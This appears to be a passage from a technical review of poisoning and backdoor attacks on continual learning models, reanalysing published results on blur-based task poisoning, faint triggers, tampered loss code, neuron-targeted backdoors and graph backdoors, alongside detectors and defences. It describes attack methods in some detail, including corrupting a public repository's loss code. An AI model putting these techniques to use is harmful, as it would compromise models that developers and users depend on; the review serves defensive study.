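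| Method | Attack | Tasks 1–3 | Task 4 (poisoned) | Tasks 5–6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | None | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| LwF | BASE | 17.3 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| LwF | BAIT | 23.5 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 39.9 |
| EWC | None | 17.8 | 35.9 | 57.2 | 33.9 |
| EWC | BASE | 19.0 | 25.6 | 57.4 | 32.9 |
| EWC | BAIT | 18.2 | 22.4 | 56.8 | 31.8 |

With LwF, BASE removes 13 of the 31 points of accuracy the model would otherwise keep on tasks 1 to 3, but barely affects later tasks. BAIT harms the earlier tasks less but lowers accuracy on the later ones by 7.4 points. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that a planted shortcut interferes with later learning more than a uniform change in the images does, but they did not test this directly.

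Some of the damage may arise because LwF uses the new task's images to preserve the old model's behaviour. When those images are blurred, LwF preserves the old model's behaviour on blurred images, but the old tasks' test images are sharp. Learning without memorizing, a related method that also relies on the new images, lost a similar amount. Its average fell from 49.3% to 40.0% under both attacks.

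Straight after the poisoned task, some of the attacks had lowered EWC's accuracy on earlier tasks by 8 to 13 points. By the end of training, the clean model had forgotten those tasks too and the difference had disappeared, so the small changes with EWC do not show that it resists the attack. On CIFAR-10, the clean EWC model finished with an average of only 18.2%, and BASE appeared to raise this slightly, to 18.6%.

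Whether BAIT or BASE is the stronger attack depends on the dataset. Pawlak and colleagues describe BAIT as stronger even though it alters half as many images, and on CIFAR-10 it cut LwF's average accuracy by 14.5 points, while BASE cut it by only 2.7. On CIFAR-100 the two attacks were about equal. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 20 classes in the poisoned task, BASE cut accuracy by 11.6 points and BAIT by 6.2, and BASE also did more harm to the later tasks. BAIT may lose its advantage because blurring one of the two classes in a CIFAR-10 task identifies the label exactly, whereas blurring ten of twenty only halves the options.

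### The same poison in joint training

Pawlak and colleagues poisoned the same two classes of CIFAR-10 in ordinary joint training to see how much of the damage depends on the order of the data. They also tested a continual learner that stores 2,000 old images and otherwise trains normally. The table gives final accuracy (%).

| Training | Attack | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 (poisoned) | Tasks 4–5 | All five |
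|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF | BASE | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| LwF | BAIT | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Joint | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint | BASE | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
| Joint | BAIT | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| Stored images | None | 73.9 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 79.1 |
| Stored images | BASE | 74.7 | 0.0 | 86.9 | 64.6 |
| Stored images | BAIT | 73.8 | 35 | 86.9 | 71.3 |

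In joint training, the poison does not harm the other eight classes. The model sees their clean images throughout training and can treat blur as a sign of the two poisoned classes. It therefore almost never assigns a sharp test image to the poisoned classes, and accuracy on them falls to nearly zero. Under BAIT, the model fails only on the blurred class, so accuracy on the pair falls to about half its normal level.

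Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training. This is true of damage to other classes, but not always of overall damage. BASE lowers the joint model's overall accuracy by 18.2 points and LwF's by 2.7. LwF keeps most of its accuracy on the poisoned task because it learns that task's two classes from blurred images alone. Blur would be a useful clue only if LwF saw sharp images alongside them.

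Like joint training, the stored images protect every other task but leave the poisoned task worse off, with 0% accuracy under BASE. The results are similar for GDumb, a method that trains a model from scratch on only its stored examples. This protection depends on the stored images being clean, and the attack by Perla and colleagues targets those images.

### How much of the task the attacker must corrupt

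The attack has to corrupt almost every image in the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in half of the task's classes was much less effective than corrupting every image in those classes. In a wider set of tests, the poison lowered accuracy when it covered at least 90% of each class, even at moderate severity. Below 90%, the drop was negligible even at the highest severity. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so about 100 clean images per class are enough to make the attack much less effective.

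Research on "unlearnable" data, which owners alter to stop others from training on it, has found a similar threshold in joint training. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) changed each CIFAR-10 pixel by no more than ε = 8/255. When they altered every training image, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 92% to 13%. With 60% of the images altered, accuracy stayed near 89%, and it dropped sharply only once the altered share passed 80%.

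They explain this with a short calculation. Let a be the share of altered images, and let L_c and L_u be the average loss on clean and altered images. One training step of size η changes the clean loss by about

−η ∇L_c · [a ∇L_u + (1 − a) ∇L_c]

In their measurements the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, so the first product is close to zero and the change is

−η (1 − a) ‖∇L_c‖²

The altered images slow learning from the clean ones but do not reverse it. The clean images contribute a fifth of each step at a = 0.8 and stop contributing only at a = 1. Liu and colleagues also found that altering a single class harmed mainly that class, as in the joint-training results for STP.

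The parallel is limited because those changes were calculated to make images useless for training, while a model can still learn something from a blurred photograph. But the parallel suggests why a continual learner is more exposed, since without stored examples it has no clean images of the old classes.

### Severity, mixed corruptions and position

An attacker who cannot usefully vary the share of corrupted images can still vary how severely the images are corrupted. Pawlak and colleagues found that the mildest corruption affects only the poisoned task and acts much like data augmentation, the slight random changes that developers add on purpose. More severe corruption does more damage across all tasks but is also more likely to be noticed.

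Using several corruptions instead of one mostly weakens the attack's effect on other tasks. The variants MULTIBASE and MULTIBAIT divide the affected classes among blur, noise, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, while BASE and BAIT use only blur in this comparison. With LwF on CIFAR-100, MULTIBAIT lowered average accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 8.9 for BAIT. MULTIBASE lowered it by 8.3, compared with 9.7 for BASE. Pawlak and colleagues do not explain the difference, but blur may be more harmful than some of the other four corruptions.

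The pattern also has exceptions. MULTIBASE cut accuracy on the poisoned task to 28.7%, compared with 45.5% under BASE, probably because giving different classes different corruptions creates shortcuts that BASE lacks. It also harmed the later tasks more than BASE did, and with EWC it lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 1.0 for BASE.

Poisoning the first task did the most harm in tests of BAIT on CIFAR-10, because the model never learned good features to build on. Pawlak and colleagues consider this a lesser concern because, they argue, developers have more control over the first task than over later ones.

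### Regularization moves the damage

In LwF, λ controls how strongly the model preserves old outputs. At λ = 1, the attack lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 3.1 points and on later tasks by 12.6. At λ = 10, the drops were 7.1 and 7.4, the same as for BAIT on CIFAR-100 in the first table. If both results come from that experiment, the average drop across the five unpoisoned tasks was 6.9 points at λ = 1 and 7.2 at λ = 10. Raising λ moved the damage from later tasks to earlier ones without reducing it.

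The total risk did not fall within this range, although Pawlak and colleagues argue that a less plastic model is at less risk from poisoning. Their argument does hold for a fully frozen model, which cannot be harmed. Some of the increase for earlier tasks may arise because a model with a higher λ remembers more of them, so poisoning can make it forget more.

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) found the opposite pattern in a study with no attacker. It used a version of CIFAR-100 in which half the classes in a task appear mostly in greyscale and the other half mostly in colour. This is close to BAIT, with colour in place of blur. Lee, Jung and Moon measured how often a correct answer changed when they switched an image between colour and greyscale. In two-task experiments, a bias in task 1 spread forward to task 2, more so when the method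 favoured stability, and a bias in task 2 spread back to task 1, more so when the method favoured plasticity.

The two studies measure different things, and much of their disagreement about later tasks may come from when the bad data appears. Lee and colleagues put the bias in task 1, when the model had no earlier learning to preserve, so a stronger emphasis on stability could only help the bias last. In STP the poison arrives in task 4, and a high λ also limits how much the model learns from it. The disagreement about earlier tasks is harder to explain, although LwF's reliance on the corrupted images may contribute.

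Lee and colleagues also found harmful correlations in ordinary data, such as a set of celebrity portraits in which young women and old men are over-represented. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, likewise report that biased training data can lead continual learners to rely on shortcuts and perform much worse. A developer could suffer something like BAIT by accident, for instance if the images of one class came from a badly focused camera.

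### Is this the most constrained attacker?

Pawlak and colleagues call STP the most constrained threat model considered so far. This is reasonable in terms of the attacker's knowledge, since an attacker using BASE does not need to look at the images it blurs, and one using BAIT needs only their labels.

STP's write access, however, is among the largest of any published attack. On CIFAR-100, BASE alters 5,000 images, or 10% of the stream, and BAIT alters 2,500. The label flipping that Li and Ditzler tested alongside PACOL also required no knowledge of the model. It did serious damage at a rate of 1% in two tasks, but it needed images from the old task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* describes a backdoor that, like STP, influences the training of only one task.

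The need for near-total write access is also hard to reconcile with the situation that motivates STP. Pawlak and colleagues imagine a developer who collects data from several providers, one of whom is malicious and does not know when the developer will use its data. If two providers each supplied half the images of every class, the malicious one could corrupt only 50% of them, far below the 90% at which the attack starts to work. STP therefore threatens developers who get all the images of a class from one source.

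### Why the developer's own accuracy checks can miss it

Validation images held back from a poisoned task are corrupted too. In the cats and trucks example, the validation images are also blurred cats and sharp trucks, so a model that has learned only the shortcut scores 100%.

Pawlak and colleagues found that validation accuracy on the poisoned task looked reasonable under all four attacks, while accuracy on clean test images was much lower. With LwF on CIFAR-100, clean-test accuracy on task 4 right after training was 78.9% without an attack, 64.4% under BASE and 52.2% under BAIT. The developer has no clean test set to reveal this drop. The developer also can't know in advance how hard a new task should be, so a somewhat low score would not prove poisoning. Testing on images of the same classes from an independent source would expose the problem.

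### Testing each update and rolling it back

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence based instead on changes inside the model. The developer saves the weights before each task, trains, and then tests whether the model has changed suspiciously. If it has, the developer restores the saved weights and skips the task.

They describe the test as based on task vectors. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector as a model's weights after training on a task minus its weights before. The STP detector's algorithm instead compares activations, the signals inside the network as it processes images. It measures the distance between the average activations before and after training at each layer, and adds up these distances layer by layer. The detector then measures the angle at which the running total rises with depth.

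In an invented example with five layers, a clean task moves the layers by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the running total rises from 0.2 to 1.7. That is a rise of 1.5 over four steps, an angle of about 21°. A poisoned task moves them by 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, so the total rises by 3.2 and the angle is about 39°. The test therefore checks whether the layers after the first have moved more than usual.

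To set the threshold, the developer trains several times on a task known to be clean, with different random seeds, and in the simplest version uses the largest angle as the threshold. An unusual but clean task may also move the layers far enough to exceed the threshold. If the attacker has poisoned the task used to set the threshold, it may be too high to catch later attacks.

### How many alarms would be false

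Pawlak and colleagues report that, with the largest clean angle as the threshold, the detector classified 92.3% of tasks correctly in the BASE test and 86.2% in the BAIT test. It caught 80% of BASE attacks and 60% of BAIT attacks. They also state that 92% of the tasks in the test were clean, so a detector that labeled every task clean would be right 92% of the time, about the same as the BASE result and better than the BAIT result.

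The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would also be poor. Out of 1,000 tasks, 80 would be poisoned, and the detector would catch 64 of them under BASE. To classify 923 tasks correctly overall, it would also have to classify 859 of the 920 clean tasks correctly, so the other 61 would be false alarms. Its precision would be 64/125, or 51%. Under BAIT, it would catch 48 attacks and raise 106 false alarms, for a precision of 31%.

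But the 92% figure does not match the paper's detailed results. For BAIT, the detector correctly classified 97.8% of clean tasks and 60% of poisoned ones. If 92% of tasks had been clean, its overall accuracy would have been 94.8%, not 86.2%. Every complete row of the results fits a test set of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 69% accurate on such a set, so the real one is clearly useful. It caught 16 of the 20 BASE attacks and 12 of the 20 BAIT attacks, with one false alarm in each case, which gives a precision of 94% for BASE and 92% for BAIT.

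Attacks should be rarer in practice than in this test, and precision falls as they become rarer. The table assumes that the detection rates and the false alarm rate of 1 in 45 stay the same.

| Share of tasks poisoned | Precision, BASE | Precision, BAIT |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (20 of 65, as in the test) | 94% | 92% |
| 8% | 76% | 70% |
| 1% | 27% | 21% |

This is a common problem in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. If there are 100 harmless cases for every attack, about half its alarms are false. For rare attacks, the paper recommends reporting precision and recall (the share of attacks caught), which Pawlak and colleagues plot against each other.

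The precision estimates for rarer attacks are uncertain because they depend on a single false alarm among the 45 clean tasks. If there had been two, precision at an 8% attack rate would have been 61% for BASE and 54% for BAIT.

Each false alarm makes the developer throw away everything the model learned from a clean task. In a stream of 1,000 tasks with 80 BASE attacks, the detector would remove 64 poisoned tasks, miss 16 and discard about 20 clean ones. A slightly lower threshold, the 90th percentile of the clean angles, did better in the same test, catching 85% of BASE attacks and 70% of BAIT attacks with no extra false alarms. Lowering it to the 75th percentile raised those rates to 95% and 80%, but the detector flagged a fifth of the clean tasks.

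## What changes when the attacker can also alter test inputs or training code?

STP works only if the attacker corrupts nearly every image of a class. A backdoor needs far less poison, as little as 1% of one task's training data, but the attacker must also add the trigger to the test images it wants misclassified. Some attackers also alter the training code, or run part of the training themselves, so that the backdoor keeps working as the model learns new tasks.

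### Accuracy on triggered images

In their attack on EWC, Umer and colleagues poisoned 1% of each affected task and report accuracy on task 1 for test sets in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the images have the grey square. Each of these figures mixes two groups of images. If q is the share with the trigger,

accuracy = (1 − q) × (accuracy on clean images) + q × (accuracy on triggered images)

After four poisoned tasks on permuted MNIST, accuracy was 98.0% on clean test images and 68.6% when half the test images had triggers. Accuracy on the triggered images alone was therefore about 39%. The test sets with triggers in 10% and 25% of images give nearly the same result. The table shows the same calculation for all three versions of the attack, using the test sets with triggers in 50% of images.

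| Poisoned tasks | Permuted MNIST: clean (%) | Permuted MNIST: triggered (%) | Split MNIST: clean (%) | Split MNIST: triggered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 98.0 | 39 | 98.6 | 54 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.0 | 83 | 98.3 | 54 |
| 5 | 98.1 | 85 | 96.4 | 54 |

Umer and colleagues write in their abstract that an attacker can easily compromise the network's memory by poisoning 1% of even a single task. The claim holds on split MNIST, where poisoning one task does as much damage as poisoning four. It is much weaker on permuted MNIST, where the model still classifies 85% of triggered images correctly after one poisoned task.

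On split MNIST, Umer and colleagues expected the model to give triggered images one of the false labels from the later tasks (2, 4, 6 or 8), which would have put accuracy near zero. Accuracy was instead 54%, so the trigger disrupted the model, but apparently not in the way the attacker intended. Guessing between 0 and 1 would give a similar accuracy. The figure is also almost exactly the share of ones among the test images, so the model may have called every triggered image a 1.

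On split MNIST, the single-task attack looks slightly more damaging than the other two versions only because accuracy on clean images was about two points lower. Triggered accuracy in the table was the same for all three. Umer and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the trigger forms a stronger link with one false label than with several. They did not test the trigger on an unpoisoned model, so the square itself may account for some of the errors.

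Umer and colleagues call the result forgetting, but the model still performs well on task 1 when the square is absent, so backward transfer measured on clean images would be close to zero.

### Triggers too faint to see

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) replaced the easily spotted grey square with a faint frame, made by raising black pixels around the digit from 0 to 0.03. They poisoned 1% of every task except the target. Their follow-up, *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, poisons only the last of five tasks and also uses colour photographs, on which the frame is a watermark at 1% strength.

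The table shows accuracy on task 1 in the follow-up's domain-incremental tests. The attacker put the trigger on every test image from task 1 except those that already belonged to the false class.

| Benchmark | Victim | No attack (%) | Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | EWC | 88 | 10 |
| Rotated MNIST | Generative replay | 95 | 11 |
| Split MNIST | Generative replay | 96 | 46 |
| Split SVHN | Generative replay | 63 | 14 |
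| Split CIFAR-10 | Generative replay | 81 | 40 |

Accuracy doesn't fall to zero because the attacker leaves some images untouched. On a ten-class task, a trigger that works every time leaves about 10% of the images correctly classified, and on a two-class task it can leave about half. On split CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99% of the images that had it.

One poisoned task is therefore enough on these benchmarks, unlike on permuted MNIST. Umer and Polikar point out that the attacker can exploit the similarity between tasks. A digit rotated by 30 degrees still resembles the upright digit, so a link learned in task 5 carries over to task 1. The scrambled digits in permuted MNIST have much less in common with unscrambled ones. Trigger size may also matter, since a five-pixel-wide frame around the edge of an MNIST image covers 460 of its 784 pixels, while the grey square covers nine.

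Attacking generative replay requires more access than attacking EWC, because the attacker needs data from the target task and must know that the victim uses replay. Replay keeps training the model on the correct labels for task 1, so the attacker counters it by hiding triggered, mislabelled task 1 images in the data of later tasks. Even if the frame is faint, this can be as easy to catch as label flipping, because in class-incremental split MNIST the attacker adds ones labelled 0 to a task of eights and nines.

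### Do later tasks erase the backdoor?

Umer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the model will not forget the attacker's misinformation over time, because EWC protects it like anything else the model has learned. But all three versions of their attack poison the final task, as do both versions of Umer and Polikar's, so the model never trains on a clean task afterward. These experiments show that a backdoor inserted during a later task can affect an earlier one, but they don't test whether the backdoor survives further training.

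Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) did test this in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*. They poisoned the first of ten permuted MNIST tasks with a 6 × 6 checkerboard and left the other nine clean. Their attacker can read and alter only the poisoned task and knows nothing about the model. With EWC and about 60 poisoned images (0.1% of task 1), average accuracy on triggered images from all ten tasks was 14.5% at the end of training, about 80 points lower than without the attack. Training on nine clean tasks did not remove the backdoor, which also worked on tasks the attacker had never seen.

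Backdoors spread more easily to later tasks than to earlier ones. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task of a generative replay model, accuracy on triggered images from every later task fell to nearly zero. When they poisoned the last task instead, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by only about 30%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the protected knowledge of an old task competes with the trigger, whereas a new task has no such knowledge. This may also help explain why poisoning one task had so little effect on permuted MNIST in the experiments by Umer and colleagues, where the backdoor was planted in task 5 and had to affect task 1.

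Replay can renew a backdoor. On split MNIST, Zhong and colleagues found that the generator reproduced the checkerboard trigger in its imitations of old images, even for digits from tasks that the attacker had not poisoned. Each new task then trained the model on the trigger again. In contrast, Kang and colleagues designed triggers that the generator would lose, because their attack depends on that loss.

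On split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor spread less well. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models forgot the backdoor just as they forgot most of what they learned on these harder tasks. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) reports similar fading in models that developers periodically fine-tune on new data. The backdoors gradually weakened until they stopped working, and more updates and higher learning rates sped this up.

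Forgetting cannot be the only reason backdoors fade. Guo, Kumar and Tourani, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2025), found that they also faded in models that stayed accurate on old tasks. They planted three existing types of backdoor in the first task of split CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 with LwF, which averages 88% accuracy on this benchmark without an attack. Training on each new task moved the weights far from where the attacker had left them. For one image of a dog, heat maps of the regions behind the model's decision centred on the trigger at first. As the model learned more tasks, they shifted to the dog's face, and the model again classified the image as a dog.

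Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors are ineffective in continual learning, but their averages support this less clearly. Under LwF, the three backdoors succeeded on 73% to 75% of triggered images, averaged over the five tasks. Even if they succeeded on every triggered image after task 1, they must have averaged at least 66% after the other four, which is a substantial drop but far from a complete failure.

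The early claim and the later findings are compatible if a backdoor lasts only when the method's protection covers the trigger. EWC calculates its importance values from the poisoned data, so it can protect the weights that respond to the trigger. Generative replay protects the backdoor if the generator reproduces the trigger, which is easier for MNIST digits than for photographs. LwF preserves the old model's outputs only on the new task's images, none of which contain the trigger, so it doesn't protect the backdoor even when ordinary accuracy survives. This explanation fits the results, although the experiments were not designed to test it. It implies that the "not forgotten" claim is fair for backdoors on permuted MNIST but does not generalize well.

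### Finding the trigger or overpowering it

Zhong and colleagues also tested a way to find the poisoned images. After each task, the developer groups the training images by the model's prediction and splits each group into two clusters according to the network's internal signals. Triggered images and clean images of the same predicted class produce different signals, so they should separate. In the last permuted MNIST task, 3,000 of the 60,000 images were triggered. One cluster contained 2,896 of them and only 125 clean images.

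The test suited the defence in two ways. All the poison had the same false label, and the procedure used the poison rate to decide what size of cluster to look for. A real developer would not know that rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the developer would look for a cluster of 60 images.

Umer and Polikar's own defence, presented in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), exploits the faintness of their trigger. It aims to classify triggered images correctly rather than to find the poisoned images. The developer does not need to know the target task, the target class or the trigger's shape, size or position, and can use any continual learning method. According to Umer's dissertation on the same defence, the model learns a second, visible pattern during training that overpowers the attacker's faint one. The defence considerably improved robustness in tests with generative and exemplar replay on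 MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The defence assumes that the attacker's pattern is the weaker of the two. An attacker willing to use a visible trigger, such as the original grey square, might therefore evade it.

### Altering the training code

Guo and colleagues propose two backdoors designed to last. The attacker in the Blind Task Backdoor never sees the training data, the weights or the training settings. It changes the code that calculates the model's error, for example in a public code repository, and the developer runs that code on every task. During training, the code copies a few images, adds the trigger and a false label, and minimizes

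L_blind = L(x, y) + λ L(x⁺, y⁺)

where x and y are clean images and their labels, x⁺ and y⁺ are the triggered images and their false labels, and λ makes up for the small number of triggered images. The code also limits how far the loss on each earlier task may rise, to 5% in the experiments. Checking that limit requires data from earlier tasks, so the code would have to keep some examples or use ones that the victim stores.

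An attacker who alters the training code cannot see the data or the weights, but the altered code reads every batch of data, creates poison in every task and updates the weights at every step. Code access belongs in a separate column, because classifying attacks only by data access and model access would make this attacker look like the weakest of all.

### Controlling the training of one task

In the Latent Task Backdoor, the attacker controls the whole training process for one task, including its data, loss and weights, then returns the model to the developer, who trains all later tasks with clean data and code. The STP attacker is also limited to one task, but can only change images.

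The attacker first calculates how important each neuron is to the task, using the same Fisher values as EWC. It takes roughly the top 2% and selects 70% of those if the victim uses a regularization-based method, or 90% if it uses replay, so it needs to know which type of method the victim uses. It then adds a small fixed value to the selected neurons' weights and trains the model to minimize

L_latent = L(x⁺, y⁺) + max(0, L(x, y) − ε)

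Here ε is a loss threshold, not a perturbation bound, and Guo and colleagues set it to a tenth of the backdoor loss. If the backdoor loss is 0.5, ε is 0.05. A clean loss of 0.04 adds nothing because it is below the threshold, so training concentrates on the trigger. If the clean loss rises to 0.20, the excess of 0.15 is added, which pushes the model to recover its normal accuracy.

The choice of neurons matters because training on later tasks changes the weights of important neurons relatively little. In a ResNet-18 trained on split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM, a replay method, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average over later tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. The sets of neurons used by any two tasks overlapped by at most 6.4%. When Guo and colleagues put the backdoor in random neurons instead, it began to fail as soon as the model learned task 2.

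They tested both attacks on split MNIST, permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-10, using two network architectures and six continual learning methods (EWC, SI, LwF, generative replay, A-GEM and XdG, which uses a different part of the network for each task). With a fixed 4 × 4 trigger, the Latent Task Backdoor succeeded on 82% to 95% of triggered images and the Blind Task Backdoor on 85% to 99%. The next table compares both attacks with an ordinary backdoor on split CIFAR-10 using LwF.

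| Attack | Access during training | Average success over five tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (ordinary fixed trigger) | Data of task 1 | 75 |
| Latent Task Backdoor | Full control of training on task 1 | 90 |
| Blind Task Backdoor | Loss code for every task | 92 |

Controlling the training of task 1 as well as its data thus adds about 15 points. Altering the code for all five tasks adds only two more. The comparison is approximate because Guo and colleagues do not give the poison rate for BadNets.

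The Latent Task Backdoor can noticeably reduce clean accuracy. On split MNIST with the smaller network, five of the six methods lost 7 to 9 percentage points from a normal score of 99% or 100%. A developer who knew how easy the benchmark is would probably investigate the drop.

Two further experiments illustrate what test-time access could mean in practice. In one, the trigger was an orange ball, and the attacker only had to place it in front of the camera. The backdoor worked on 86% of 200 such photographs with LwF and on 82% with generative replay. In the other, a language model sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and adding the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford to a post about hockey made the model classify it as baseball. This worked 93% of the time on average over ten tasks, and 85% of the time after the last task.

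Guo and colleagues report that the Latent Task Backdoor evades two defences. SentiNet looks for a region of the image that forces the same answer when pasted onto other images. I-BAU searches for small changes that set off a backdoor and retrains the model to ignore them. With LwF, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 89.5% under SentiNet and to 88% under I-BAU. But the attacker had added a term to the loss to counter each defence, so the results apply to an attacker who knows in advance which defence the developer will use, and don't show how well the standard attack would work against either defence.

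### A backdoor in graph data

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) extends this kind of attack to graphs, such as networks of research papers linked by citations. The model classifies each paper, or node, using information from neighbouring nodes. The trigger is a small cluster of extra nodes that the attacker attaches to the node it wants misclassified. The attacker must therefore be able to add nodes and links to the graph at test time.

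In BadGCL, the attacker has white-box access during the first task, knows the continual learning method and can change any part of that task's training, but has no access afterwards. The attacker trains a clean model, then designs a trigger whose gradient resembles that of the clean task, so that a method protecting the task will also protect the backdoor. PACOL also matches gradients, but it imitates a mislabelled example in order to erase an old task. BadGCL's second objective keeps the trigger's effect steady as information passes from node to node. Finally, the attacker briefly trains the model on the triggered nodes.

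Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the backdoor's loss after later clean tasks, where a low loss means that the backdoor still works. The limit is the sum of the clean loss on the first task when the attacker leaves, the increase in that loss that the continual learning method allows, the initial gap between the backdoor's loss and the clean loss, and terms that grow with the distance the weights move during later training. These last terms are larger if the trigger is big, densely connected or unsteady in its effect. If the model still performs well on the first task and its weights move little, the backdoor must survive.

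The limit is less informative when the weights move a lot, because a high limit does not show whether the loss actually rises. Li and colleagues argue that protection against forgetting keeps the movement small. This is doubtful for replay, which does not penalize weight changes. In a small network on split MNIST, Guo and colleagues measured an average weight change of 9.5 for A-GEM and 3.9 for EWC. Two of the three methods in BadGCL's main results use replay, so the theorem may explain little of BadGCL's success against those two.

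The experiments cover four graph datasets with 20 to 35 tasks each. In the main results, the backdoor succeeded at the end of training on 97% to 99.9% of triggered nodes in the task-incremental scenario and on 95% to 99.9% in the class-incremental one. Clean accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the unpoisoned model's. On CoraFull, a citation network, the backdoor still worked 98.7% of the time after 34 clean tasks in the class-incremental scenario.

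Li and colleagues also adapted the Latent Task Backdoor to graphs. It succeeded 78% to 85% of the time in the task-incremental scenario but only 3% to 6% in the class-incremental one. Guo and colleagues tested the original attack in the task-incremental scenario, so it may depend on that easier setting. In class-incremental learning, a model that has stopped predicting the first task's classes can no longer output the attacker's label, even when the trigger is present.

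The adapted attack may also have been a poor version of the original. It cut clean class-incremental accuracy on CoraFull from 78% to 39%, and proportional losses were similar or larger on most of the other combinations. Most of the older graph backdoors in the comparison left accuracy on CoraFull below 20%. Altering a small share of one task out of 35 should not make a model forget nearly everything, and a model in that state is unlikely to retain a backdoor. This does not affect BadGCL's own success rates, but its lead over the other attacks is probably exaggerated.

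None of the five defences that Li and colleagues tried on CoraFull removed the backdoor. Umer and Polikar's defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 99.5% to 96.8% in the task-incremental scenario, perhaps because it was designed to overpower a faint pattern rather than a cluster of extra nodes. The most effective defence, A²GBD, reduced the rate to 91.8% but also lowered clean accuracy by 8 points.

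## How much depends on the number of poisoned tasks and on knowing what comes next?

The experiments described so far use at most a few dozen tasks, too few to show whether an attacker has to keep poisoning as the stream grows or whether a few poisoned tasks do lasting damage. In an ICML 2026 paper, Hu and Duan study this question mathematically for an attacker who always knows the current model and dataset.

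### When a learner can recover

Hu and Duan consider any learner that updates its weights after task t by this rule:

w_t minimizes L_t(w) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1})

L_t is the error on task t, and the matrix H_t sets how strongly the learner holds each combination of weights near its previous value. EWC corresponds to one choice of H_t. The learner succeeds if its excess risk, the extra error compared with the best single model for all the tasks, shrinks to zero as the number of tasks T grows.

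The answer depends on whether the number of poisoned tasks grows as fast as T (frequent), whether the permitted change to each one grows as fast as T (unbounded), and whether the changes have a non-zero average (shifted).

| Number of poisoned tasks | Size of each change | Average change | Result for regularization-based learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No provable convergence |
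| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No provable convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Converges, with a detector |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Converges, faster with a special penalty |

A running average shows where these results come from. Suppose each clean task gives an estimate of the same number, and the learner sets H_t to t − 1. The estimate from task t then gets a weight of 1/t, so the learner ends up weighting all tasks equally. If the attacker shifts K of the T estimates by m, the average is off by Km/T. The next table gives the typical error for four attacks, leaving out ordinary noise.

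| Tasks (T) | 10 tasks shifted by 5 | A tenth of tasks shifted by 5 | Every task changed by +5 or −5 at random | 10 tasks shifted by √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Ten poisoned tasks do less damage as the stream grows, but poisoning a tenth of all tasks does the same damage at any stream length. Random changes largely cancel out unless their size grows with the stream. For example, if the attacker changed each of the T tasks by +√T or −√T at random, the typical error would stay at 1 as T grows.

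Infrequent attacks can also do permanent damage if nothing limits their size, since ten shifts of size T would leave the average off by 10. The last column assumes that a detector catches every shift much larger than √T, which gives a squared error of K²/T, the rate in Hu and Duan's theorem.

"No provable convergence" describes the worst case. Hu and Duan write in their abstract that "no defense succeeds" when an attacker poisons a fixed share of tasks in these ways, but the theorem is narrower. Its proof uses an attacker who poisons every task. In the shifted case, the attacker moves every task by the same amount, so the data look identical to clean data about a different number, and no learner could recover the original number.

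Poisoning a tenth of the tasks is a weaker attack. A learner that kept every estimate could take their median, which would be off by only about 0.14 if the clean estimates had a standard deviation of 1. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every frequent attack of these types, but some of those attacks may still fail.

### Detecting poison from two updates

Hu and Duan's detector, called task-to-task verification, tells new poison from a clean task's correction of old poison by combining the last two updates into one score:

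d_t = ‖D₁(w_t − w_{t−1}) − D₂(w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})‖

The matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on the penalties and on the curvature of the loss for the two tasks. Hu and Duan choose them so that the influence of the older weights w_{t−2} cancels out. For the running average, D₁ is t and D₂ is t − 2, and the score reduces to the difference between the last two tasks' estimates.

Suppose old poison has left the average at 3 after eight tasks, and the correct value is 0. Clean estimates of 0 from tasks 9 and 10 move the average to 2.67 and then 2.40. The score at task 10 is 0, even though the weights are still changing. If the attacker shifts the estimate from task 10 by 5, the average rises from 2.67 to 2.90. The score is then 5, even though the average moves less than it does with clean data.

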